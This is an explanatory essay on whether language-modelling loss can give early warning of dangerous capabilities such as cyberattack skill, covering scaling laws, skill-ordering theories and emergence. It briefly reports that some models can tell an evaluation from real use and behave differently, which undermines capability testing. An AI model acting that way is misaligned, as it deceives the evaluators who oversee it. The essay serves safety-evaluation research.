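# Whether average language-modelling loss can warn of specific dangerous capabilities

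## What does language-modelling loss measure, and what would count as flagging a danger?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Loss is the standard measure of how well it does this. Each prediction receives a penalty, which is small if the model gave the actual next piece a high probability and large if it gave it a low one, and the loss is the average of these penalties. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set shared limits on how far they take their models. It is a separate and probably harder question whether loss can warn of one particular danger, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, because the average covers text of every kind.

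### Tokens, training and held-out text

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary that may hold 200,000 entries. Training has two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and code and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task.

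Developers compute loss on held-out text, which they kept out of training, because a model could score well on its training text by memorising it. They also choose what goes into the held-out set. The set in *Byte Language Models* (2026) has 18,523 documents from web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit, Wikipedia and computer code, while OpenAI's published figures come from its internal codebase. The same model would get different losses on these two sets.

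The usual loss figure also describes only the base model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this figure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do without lowering its loss.

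How much this omission matters depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models' scores with the best scores that post-trained models reached from similar amounts of pretraining compute. The base models were close to those best scores on MMLU-Pro, a test heavy on knowledge, but well below them on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

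### The arithmetic

For a held-out text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(next token | context)

Here q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

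Suppose a tokenizer splits the harbour log entry "The ferry left early" into four tokens, and a model gives them the following probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| ferry | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| left | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| early | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The penalties add up to 4.605 nats. Dividing by the four tokens gives the loss, 1.151 nats per token. The last word contributes half of the total.

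Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.151 or 3.16. The model's average uncertainty is therefore equivalent to a choice among slightly more than three equally likely tokens. Perplexity is also the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the four probabilities, which is the fourth root of their product, 0.01, or 0.316. Log-perplexity, the term in OpenAI's post, is another name for the loss.

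Loss can also be understood as a measure of compression. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) explain in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the difference between two models' losses is the number of extra nats or bits per token that the worse model needs to encode the text. This is why Pachocki describes a base model as a compressor.

Published changes in loss that look tiny can be large improvements in prediction, because they compound over many tokens. OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for a much later model whose results in mathematics astonished its makers, but it doesn't state the unit. If the figures are in nats, the geometric-mean probability of the correct token rose from about 0.37 to 0.47, and perplexity fell from 2.69 to 2.14. (If they are in bits, the probability rose from 0.50 to 0.59.) A fall of 0.23 nats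 per token makes a 100-token passage about ten billion times more probable.

However, the average loss does not show which predictions improved. In the harbour log, doubling the probability of "early" from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the loss by 0.173, and so does doubling the probability of "ferry" from 0.50 to 1.

Loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. The common remedy is to use bits per byte, which is the total penalty in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. The ferry line is 20 bytes long and has a penalty of 6.64 bits, so it scores 0.33 bits per byte. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who expects that laboratories might have to report this figure because their tokenizers differ.

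Measuring loss in bits per byte only partly corrects for differences between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, applied this measure to models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models should have scored the same, but on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. A larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel.

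Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested 85 trained versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and test scores ranged from +0.02 on grammar to −0.30 on school mathematics, where −1 would be a perfect match. But the networks' scores varied little more than repeated runs of a single network would. The result is a good reason to distrust small differences in loss between models with different tokenizers, but it isn't evidence that a large fall in loss is meaningless.

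### The floor, and the price of approaching it

No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text. After "The ferry left", the next word might be "early", "late" or "port", and even a perfect predictor could not be certain which one the writer chose. This remaining uncertainty is the irreducible entropy of the text.

Researchers estimate this floor by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to their losses. The best-known form comes from work that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

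L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this formula N is the number of parameters in the model (not the number of test tokens, as above) and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and E is what remains. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart. They found that the 2022 fit was a poor one, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is

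L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two shrinking terms add up to 0.157, and the total loss is 1.974 nats per token. The fixed floor makes up about 92% of that total. To halve the 0.157, a developer would need roughly 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data. That means about 49 times the compute, since compute grows roughly with the product of the two, yet the total loss would fall by only 4%. Halving the two terms again would take another 49 times the compute and lower the loss by half as much. Gundlach and colleagues use a simpler formula, with compute as its only input, in which each halving takes nearly 90 times the compute.

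All of this depends on E, which nobody has observed. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) equates E with the entropy of natural text, but a fitted constant may also include whatever models of that design could never learn. The 2022 fit put E at 1.693. On that fit, the same 70-billion-parameter model's loss is 0.227 above E, a gap 45% larger than on the later fit.

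The problem affects more than one paper. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that fit the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure produced. The curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss far beyond the data that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

The loss floor also depends on the text and the tokenizer. The value of 1.8 does not apply to OpenAI's codebase, where the company already reports losses below 0.8. Pachocki acknowledges that the floor there is unknown and expects that, near it, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Pachocki offers no measurement of this, but it may well be right, since models learn the easy patterns first, leaving the hard ones. If so, the gain in intelligence from a 0.02 drop in loss depends on how close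 the loss is to the floor. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to reaction time in people, which is not linearly related to intelligence.

### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. Three examples will recur.

Hazardous technical knowledge is the facts and practical know-how that would help someone make, say, a biological or chemical weapon. Cyberattack skill is the ability to find flaws in software and exploit them, often over many steps. An AI agent has already shown this skill by placing in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Targeted manipulation means fitting a message, or a long conversation, to one person's beliefs and weak points to move them towards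 something they would otherwise reject.

Technical knowledge, the ability to attack computer systems and the ability to manipulate people differ in how closely they relate to predicting text. Much technical knowledge is written down, so a model that predicts documents better has probably learned more of it. Attacking a computer system requires acting, checking the result and trying again, which is the kind of skill post-training teaches. Manipulation depends on how a particular person responds, and held-out documents contain little information about that.

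Loss can at most warn of a model's capability, not its propensity, which is how often it behaves in a given way when it could do otherwise. A model that can write working attack code but refuses 99 requests in 100 has the capability and a low propensity to use it. Further training could remove the refusals without changing the loss of the underlying base model.

The distinction also matters for direct tests, because a tester who meets only refusals may conclude that the ability is absent. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means special prompts, tools or extra training that bring out what a model can do. Elicitation can still fail because, as AAP notes, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each.

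### Four things a flag could be

A measure flags a danger if it signals that a named capability is near or present, early enough for people to act, with few misses and few false alarms. To do this, it must rank models by danger, provide a threshold, give lead time, and identify which danger is coming. Loss might meet one of these requirements well and fail the rest, so later sections test it against each.

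Ranking is the least demanding standard. It requires only that, of two models, the one with the lower loss has more of the dangerous ability. Even this can fail on ordinary questions with right answers, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. One gives the right option a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all ten right with a loss of 0.67. The other gives the right option 0.99 on nine questions and 0.10 on the last, so its loss is only 0.24 even though it gets one wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes the general point that a more confident model has better perplexity only if its accuracy rises in step.

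Schaeffer and Koyejo give a second reason. The loss on a correct multiple-choice answer splits into one part for answering with any of the options at all, one for choosing the right option, and one for spelling it out, but accuracy depends only on the second part.

A threshold is a loss value at which an ability appears, and it has to hold for more than one model. Suppose that one developer's post-training brings out an ability in a base model with a loss of 0.85, while another developer's methods bring it out only at 0.78. A shared threshold of 0.78 would miss the first developer's model, while one of 0.85 would catch it but also flag the second developer's harmless models with losses between 0.85 and 0.78.

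Lead time is the gap between the warning and the arrival of the ability, measured in training steps, compute or months. To get it from loss, a developer must know the threshold and forecast when a future model will cross it. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that such forecasts can be ambiguous, with disagreements about compute of 14-fold and 146-fold. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Gundlach and colleagues cite for 2010 to 2022, those disagreements amount to about 20 months and about three years. Both come from forecasts at 300 times the largest run in the data, so a developer forecasting only the next model should do better.

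A warning based on loss does not identify which danger is coming. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not clear in advance that abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at the losses where they did. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, said more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. Such a warning is still worth having, but guarding against biological weapons and defending computer networks require very different preparations, and the warning gives no reason to start one before the other.

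### Misses and false alarms

An alarm can miss a dangerous model or go off for a harmless one. Suppose that 5 models out of 100 have some dangerous ability, and that an alarm set at a certain loss goes off for 4 of them and for 10 of the other 95. It misses one dangerous model, and only 4 of its 14 alarms are real. Setting the alarm at a higher loss may catch the fifth model and gives earlier warning of the rest, but it also goes off for more harmless models. Unless loss separates the two groups cleanly, reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other. The right balance depends on what happens when the alarm goes off, since a false alarm that leads to a week of extra testing is far less disruptive than one that halts a training run.

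Loss tends to fall from one generation of models to the next, and most abilities improve over the same years. Models will therefore eventually cross almost any loss threshold, and some worrying ability will appear not long before or after. The threshold can then look like a useful warning when the date alone would have predicted the ability as well. In discussing OpenAI's results in mathematics, thezvi asks how much of the link between loss and ability reflects only that everything keeps improving. Better evidence would come from comparing models of about the same date with different losses, or models with the same loss and different training.

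## How much can one rare skill change the average loss?

A dangerous skill can affect the loss only to the extent that it helps a model predict the held-out text. To work out how much that is, sort the held-out tokens by subject: recipes, court rulings, organic chemistry and so on. The average loss is then

L = Σ w_i L_i

where w_i is the share of all tokens that belong to subject i, and L_i is the average loss on those tokens alone. The equation is exact, since it only groups the penalties by subject before adding them up.

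### One token in 100,000

Suppose that 1 token in 100,000 comes from some hazardous subject, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats in one model to 1 nat in the next. That is a large improvement: the geometric-mean probability of the correct token rises from 5% to 37%. If nothing else changes, the average falls by

0.00001 × (3 − 1) = 0.00002

*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives losses of about 0.904 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.902 for its later reasoning model o3. That gap of 0.002 is a hundred times the effect of the rare subject, yet the two points are almost level on a chart of OpenAI's models.

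Another comparison is with the pace of ordinary progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If those figures are in nats, the average loss fell by 0.00002 nats about every eight hours at the old pace and falls by the same amount about every 67 minutes at the new one.

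Even this example may overstate the effect. OpenAI's held-out set, its own codebase, presumably contains almost no virology, so a model could master virology without directly changing its loss on that set. Any link between virology skill and that loss would have to come from other abilities that improve at the same time.

Random variation between training runs is also much larger than 0.00002. Two runs of the same network end with slightly different losses because the starting parameters and the order of the training text are random. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 across five runs of a 50-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens, after subtracting the uncertainty from a limited held-out set. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens.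 In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three different samples of text varied by between 0.0002 and 0.0032, depending on how many examples the model processed at each step. The smallest of these figures is ten times the effect of the rare subject, and the largest is about 400 times.

These models are small, and frontier models may vary less. This is hard to check because retraining a large model with new random seeds costs too much, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out. The paper proposes instead measuring how much scores vary among the last saved copies of a single run.

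The size of the held-out set matters too. thezvi notes that OpenAI admits its set is small. In a set of a million tokens, roughly ten, or about one sentence, would concern the hazardous subject. A targeted loss, computed only on text about the subject, would avoid this dilution, but someone would first have to choose the subject and collect the text.

### What a good average guarantees

The same equation shows how little a low average reveals about any one subject. Let e_i be the excess loss on subject i, meaning the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the irreducible entropy of that text. The excess in the overall average is

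ε = Σ w_i e_i

On enough text, none of the terms can be negative, because no model beats the entropy. A single term therefore cannot exceed the whole sum, so w_j e_j ≤ ε for any subject j. Dividing by the weight gives

0 ≤ e_j ≤ ε / w_j

The upper limit applies when the model is perfect on everything except subject j.

The 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier had a loss about 0.157 nats above the estimated floor. For a subject with a weight of 1 in 100,000 in the average, this puts an upper limit of 15,700 nats per token on the model's excess loss. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.2 nats, so the limit is too high to rule anything out.

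To bring it down to 1 nat, the developer would have to reduce ε from 0.157 to 0.00001, which is almost 14 halvings. On Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, each halving takes about 49 times as much compute, so the full reduction would take more than 10²³ times as much.

The lower limit is more worrying for safety. It is zero whatever the average, so a model with a mediocre overall loss may be as good as possible on one rare subject. The average also doesn't reliably show which of two models is better on that subject. One model could beat another by 5 nats per token on the hazardous subject and still have the worse average if it were worse by just over 0.00005 nats per token on everything else.

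These limits cover every possible model, including some very strange ones. Ordinary pretraining improves many abilities together, so a model that predicts physics, medicine and computer code very well is unlikely to be helpless at chemistry. Kaplan, who objects to loss as the basis for a limit, still calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If models gain abilities in a regular order, the average loss could show which ones a model has, even though each ability has a negligible effect on it.

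### Skills in order of usefulness

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes such an order. It supposes that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a rule such as how to continue a numbered list, and the model either has it or lacks it. The model first learns the quanta that help most often, and how often they help follows a power law.

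Number the skills 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most often useful to the least. Skill k helps to predict a share p_k of all tokens:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The number α sets how fast usefulness declines down the list, and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one skill. Its loss is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. Once a model has the first n skills, its average loss is

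L_n = a + (b − a) Σ p_k, summed over all k greater than n

For large n, an integral closely approximates the sum. Since the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α, the result is

L_n ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] · n^−α

The loss above the floor a therefore falls as a power of n, the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the excess loss shrinks as N^−α, which is the form of a scaling law.

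Training data can be the bottleneck instead. Suppose the model needs at least τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill learned, n, satisfies D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss shrinks as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. With that value, a skill that helps on 1 token in 100,000 is about 4,000th on the list, and a model reaches it when about 48% of the original gap between b and a remains. If the whole gap is 2 nats, an error of 0.003 in the loss, which is typical of the variation between small training runs, would shift the estimate of n by only about 4%. Loss could thus be used to estimate quite precisely when a model reaches the skill, even though the skill lowers the average by only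 0.00002 nats.

This is a good argument for taking loss seriously. It would also explain why emergent abilities, whose scores stay near chance and then rise steeply, can appear while the overall loss falls smoothly. But developers can get a usable threshold from the model only if they know where on the list a dangerous skill is and can convert loss into a position on that list. The conversion is very sensitive to α. With an α of 0.083, halving the excess loss means learning about 4,200 times as many skills. Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, which includes a separate term for the floor, has an exponent of 0.348 for parameters, which would mean learning only about 7 times as many. The exponent depends on how much of the loss one attributes to the floor.

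### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task that satisfied their assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, and each input carried a label for one of them along with 100 random bits. The network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and each subtask used a different three. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. The network learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency as the researchers increased its size and the amount of data. Its loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly.

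The order was less consistent when Michaud and colleagues varied the network's size than when they varied its data. They suggest that the random starting parameters may affect which skills a network learns.

The theory fitted real language less well. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one model size, as the theory predicts, but on most it fell at several sizes. They call these tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that many skills contribute to predicting each one. They concede that a gradual process might explain the same curves more simply, and that the abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

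Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they computed the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to lower the loss on that token. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same mechanism inside the model, so the researchers grouped them. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many other theories.

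### What disturbs the order

Even if skills do come in discrete pieces, the order in which a model learns them depends on the training text, which developers choose. Suppose a developer repeats or adds text on the hazardous subject until it makes up 1 training token in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. With an α of 0.083, a skill with the same change in frequency would move from about 4,000th on the list to about 57th, and the model would learn it far earlier.

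The held-out text has not changed, however, so the subject's weight there is still 1 in 100,000. If the loss on the subject falls by 2 nats, the average falls by 0.00002, as before. But the extra text has displaced about 0.1% of the other training data. Under the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, losing that much data raises the 70-billion-parameter model's average loss by about 0.00003. The two effects nearly cancel, so the model acquires the skill with practically no change in its average loss. Filtering the subject out of the training text would have the opposite effects, and the average would again barely change.

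This problem most affects comparisons between developers, since they train on different mixtures of text. It can also affect comparisons of one developer's models over time. OpenAI acknowledges that, because of the text it trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on, their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general capabilities. The quantization model applies best to models trained on similar mixtures, with no special effort on the dangerous subject.

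The order also changes if some skills depend on others, a possibility Michaud and colleagues raise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares their quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which finishing one skill starts the learning of the next. In the quantization model, loss improves more slowly with training steps than with parameters (the exponents are α/(α+1) and α). The Domino model makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to published results, although its developers do not claim it fully describes how models scale.

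*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews more evidence of this kind. One study of saved copies of language models found that the models mastered component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Another found that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

Such dependencies matter a great deal for cyberattacks. Few documents record a complete attack, so its frequency in text would place it very far down the list. But text about programming languages, network protocols and common software errors is plentiful. A model that combines these pieces might be able to attack a system long before the frequency of complete attacks would suggest. A model might also have nearly all the pieces but fail because it lacks a rare one. It could then gain the ability after a further change in loss too small to notice.

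Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a future capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. This might work for factual knowledge, since a researcher can at least count the documents that contain the relevant facts. It is much less clear how to count the tokens that a talent for manipulation would help predict.

### Sudden learning under a smooth average

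The average loss can also hide the moment a model learns something. If the loss on each of a hundred subjects stays flat, drops sharply and then levels off, but the drops come at different times, the average falls almost smoothly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a way to find such drops without deciding in advance which skills to look for. They group tokens whose losses fall at the same time, and also split each token's loss according to how the parameters moved. The split is needed because a single token can depend on several skills, in which case its loss is a mixture of several curves.

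A training step changes millions of parameters at once, and one can describe the change as a movement along many separate directions. The method, called POLCA, picks directions in which the overall loss curves most sharply. It then estimates how much of each token's change in loss came from the movement along each direction. To a first approximation, the contribution of direction b to token x is

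(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

POLCA adds a correction for curvature. Summing the contributions over time produces one curve for each token and direction, and a clustering program then groups tokens with similar curves.

The researchers tried this on a small network that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column before, which is a separate skill from adding the digits in the column. When they grouped the answer tokens by their ordinary losses, they found groups for different digit positions but none for carrying. Only 51% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% when they used POLCA.

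About 36% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, meaning that their sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss did. Anyone watching only the average would have concluded that the network had little left to learn.

The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. POLCA found groups with a clear grammatical pattern, such as places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. In one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them fell as the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, rose, and vice versa. Changes like these partly cancel in any average that includes both groups.

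In both tests, however, the actual loss on the tokens in a group often fell smoothly, and only the part that POLCA attributed to one direction changed abruptly. The experiments are therefore evidence that a model can learn parts of a skill suddenly, which is weaker than showing that its performance jumped.

POLCA also has practical problems as an early-warning method. It needs frequent saved copies of the model and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and Kangaslahti and colleagues used it only on small models. They also chose the directions and grouped the curves after training had finished. A developer could use the method to learn when a skill had appeared, but would have to adapt it to get a warning during training.

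### The chance of producing a good answer at all

A rare subject has little weight in the average loss, and even on a single subject, two models with the same cross-entropy can differ greatly in what they can do after post-training. Reinforcement learning can start only if the base model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts is rewarded often, whereas one that solves it once in 20 million attempts gets almost no reward.

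Suppose a set of ten problems has one correct answer each, and two models give those answers the following probabilities.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer, first nine problems | 0.10 each | 0.50 each |
| Probability of the correct answer, tenth problem | 0.10 | 0.00000005 |
| Average cross-entropy per answer, in nats | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Problems solved with 1 attempt at each, on average | 1.0 | 4.5 |
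| Problems solved with 100 attempts at each, on average | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Model B looks far more capable on a single attempt. But if the tenth problem is the dangerous one, only model A has a realistic chance of solving it, and only model A has some ability at it that post-training could strengthen. Cross-entropy doesn't show this difference because it is the same for both models.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turned the idea into a general measure. For a prompt x and an answer y, let p(y|x) be the probability of that answer in the distribution that the training data came from, and q(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. Their coverage profile is

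Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N

with x and y drawn from the data distribution. It is the share of cases in which the model makes the answer at least N times too unlikely, so a lower value is better. In the example, Cov_100 is 0 for model A and 0.1 for model B.

Cross-entropy reflects the mean of log(p/q). This mean, the KL divergence, equals the cross-entropy of whole answers minus the entropy of the data. Coverage describes the tail of log(p/q), where the model has almost no chance of giving the right answer. Chen and colleagues prove that this tail determines success in Best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes N attempts and a checker keeps the best. They also cite earlier work in which Best-of-N results strongly indicated how well a model would do after reinforcement learning.

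A low cross-entropy does put a limit on the tail:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

For models A and B, with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and N = 100, this limit is 0.64, well above the true values of 0 and 0.1. The limit is looser for long answers because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An excess of 0.1 nats per token comes to 100 nats over a 1,000-token computer program, and the limit would then be useless unless the model made more than e^101 attempts.

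Models often do much better than this. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training tends to improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, and that coverage can avoid the penalty for long answers. In their experiments on finding paths through graphs, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the answer, but coverage did not get worse. A model may therefore be able to succeed at a long task while its loss on whole answers is still high, so a warning triggered only by low loss on long answers may come too late.

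In the same experiments, coverage also sometimes got worse as training went on, even though KL divergence kept improving. In those cases, later versions of the model had better loss but solved fewer problems when given many attempts. For small N, the two measures predicted success about equally well, but for large N, coverage predicted it better.

These were small models on an artificial task, and the theory assumes that good answers appear reasonably often in the training data. That may hold for common programming exercises, but it is doubtful for a new kind of cyberattack. Developers also usually can't compute coverage directly, because the true probabilities p(y|x) are unknown. Chen and colleagues propose substitute measures for choosing among saved versions of a model. If the danger is known and a program or an expert can check answers safely, a simpler option is to let the model make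 many attempts and count how many succeed.

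## Do specific abilities appear at a predictable loss?

If models gain abilities in a regular order, as the quantization model supposes, a given ability should appear at about the same loss in every model. Researchers first described sudden abilities by model size rather than loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

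Model size predicts abilities poorly, because a small model trained on plenty of good text can outperform a much larger one trained on less. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to computer science. Loss reflects both model size and the amount of training, so it might be a better predictor.

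### One curve for models of different sizes

The main evidence that specific abilities appear at a predictable loss comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They then gave the models 12 tests in the two languages, covering trivia, reading comprehension, common sense, exam questions and school mathematics.

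Du and colleagues trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and plotted each copy's test scores against its loss. The points from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model late in training scored about as well as a large one early in training if their losses were equal. On the trivia test, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely followed the same curves.

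On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of them. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with a higher pretraining loss and present in models with a lower one.

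This is the pattern a loss threshold would produce, but the evidence for the value of 2.2 is weaker than it appears from the number of models. None of the 28 additional models scored clearly above chance on the four hard tests, so the threshold comes from three training runs on one body of text. Du and colleagues also checked published results for four sizes of LLaMA. Most of these results lay on a common curve, but they covered only question answering and common sense. Chinese exam questions and English arithmetic problems share the same threshold, so nobody could have predicted which ability to expect from knowing that a model had crossed it.

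Parts of a single ability can also appear at different times. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) studied this with an artificial task. Each training example mixed segments of several number sequences. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, and a label marked the start of every segment. When a label came up again, the model had to work out which sequence was resuming and predict its next values. The label was the only clue to the first value, but the model could predict each later value from the one before it.

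A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to continue a resumed sequence long before it learned to restart one from its label. The two skills relied on separate circuits. Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap in saved copies of OLMo, an openly available language model, which could produce the second token of a translation well before it could reliably produce the first. Their experiments tracked training time and did not test a loss threshold, but they make it less likely that a complex ability has a single threshold. A model will pass a test that requires every part of an ability only after it has learned the last part.

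### How a smooth loss can produce sharp success

A model's score on a task can jump suddenly even when the model learns gradually. For example, if a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.90 completes the whole task about 0.5% of the time (0.90^50). Raising that probability to 0.97 lifts the completion rate to 22%, while the average loss per step falls by only 0.075 nats, from 0.105 to 0.030.

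| Success on each step | Loss per step, in nats | Success on 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.001% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 22% | 23 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 61% | 69 |

In general, if ℓ is the loss per step and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps is e^(−nℓ). The task length that a model completes with probability s is therefore

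H = ln(1/s) / ℓ

Halving the loss per step doubles the length of task that AI can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the same relation from the accuracy of each step, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses it to explain how this length might grow exponentially while the error rate per step falls slowly towards zero.

The ℓ in this formula is the loss on the steps that decide the outcome, and those steps may carry very little weight in the average loss. The average loss would help only if the model improved at those steps in line with everything else.

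Real tasks are also more complicated. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes. Correcting mistakes can matter more than lowering the loss. If the model with 0.90 accuracy per step noticed every mistake and had one independent second try, it would get each step right with probability 0.99 and complete the task 61% of the time instead of 0.5%. Post-training could teach it to do this without changing the base model's loss. A single hard step has the opposite effect. A model with 0.97 accuracy on each of 49 steps and 0.01 on the remaining step would complete the task only 0.2% of the time.

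### Is the jump only in the metric?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this kind of arithmetic explains most reports of emergence. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, a researcher who gives credit only when every token of an answer is right will see a sudden jump on long answers, while one who counts incorrect tokens will see steady progress in the same models.

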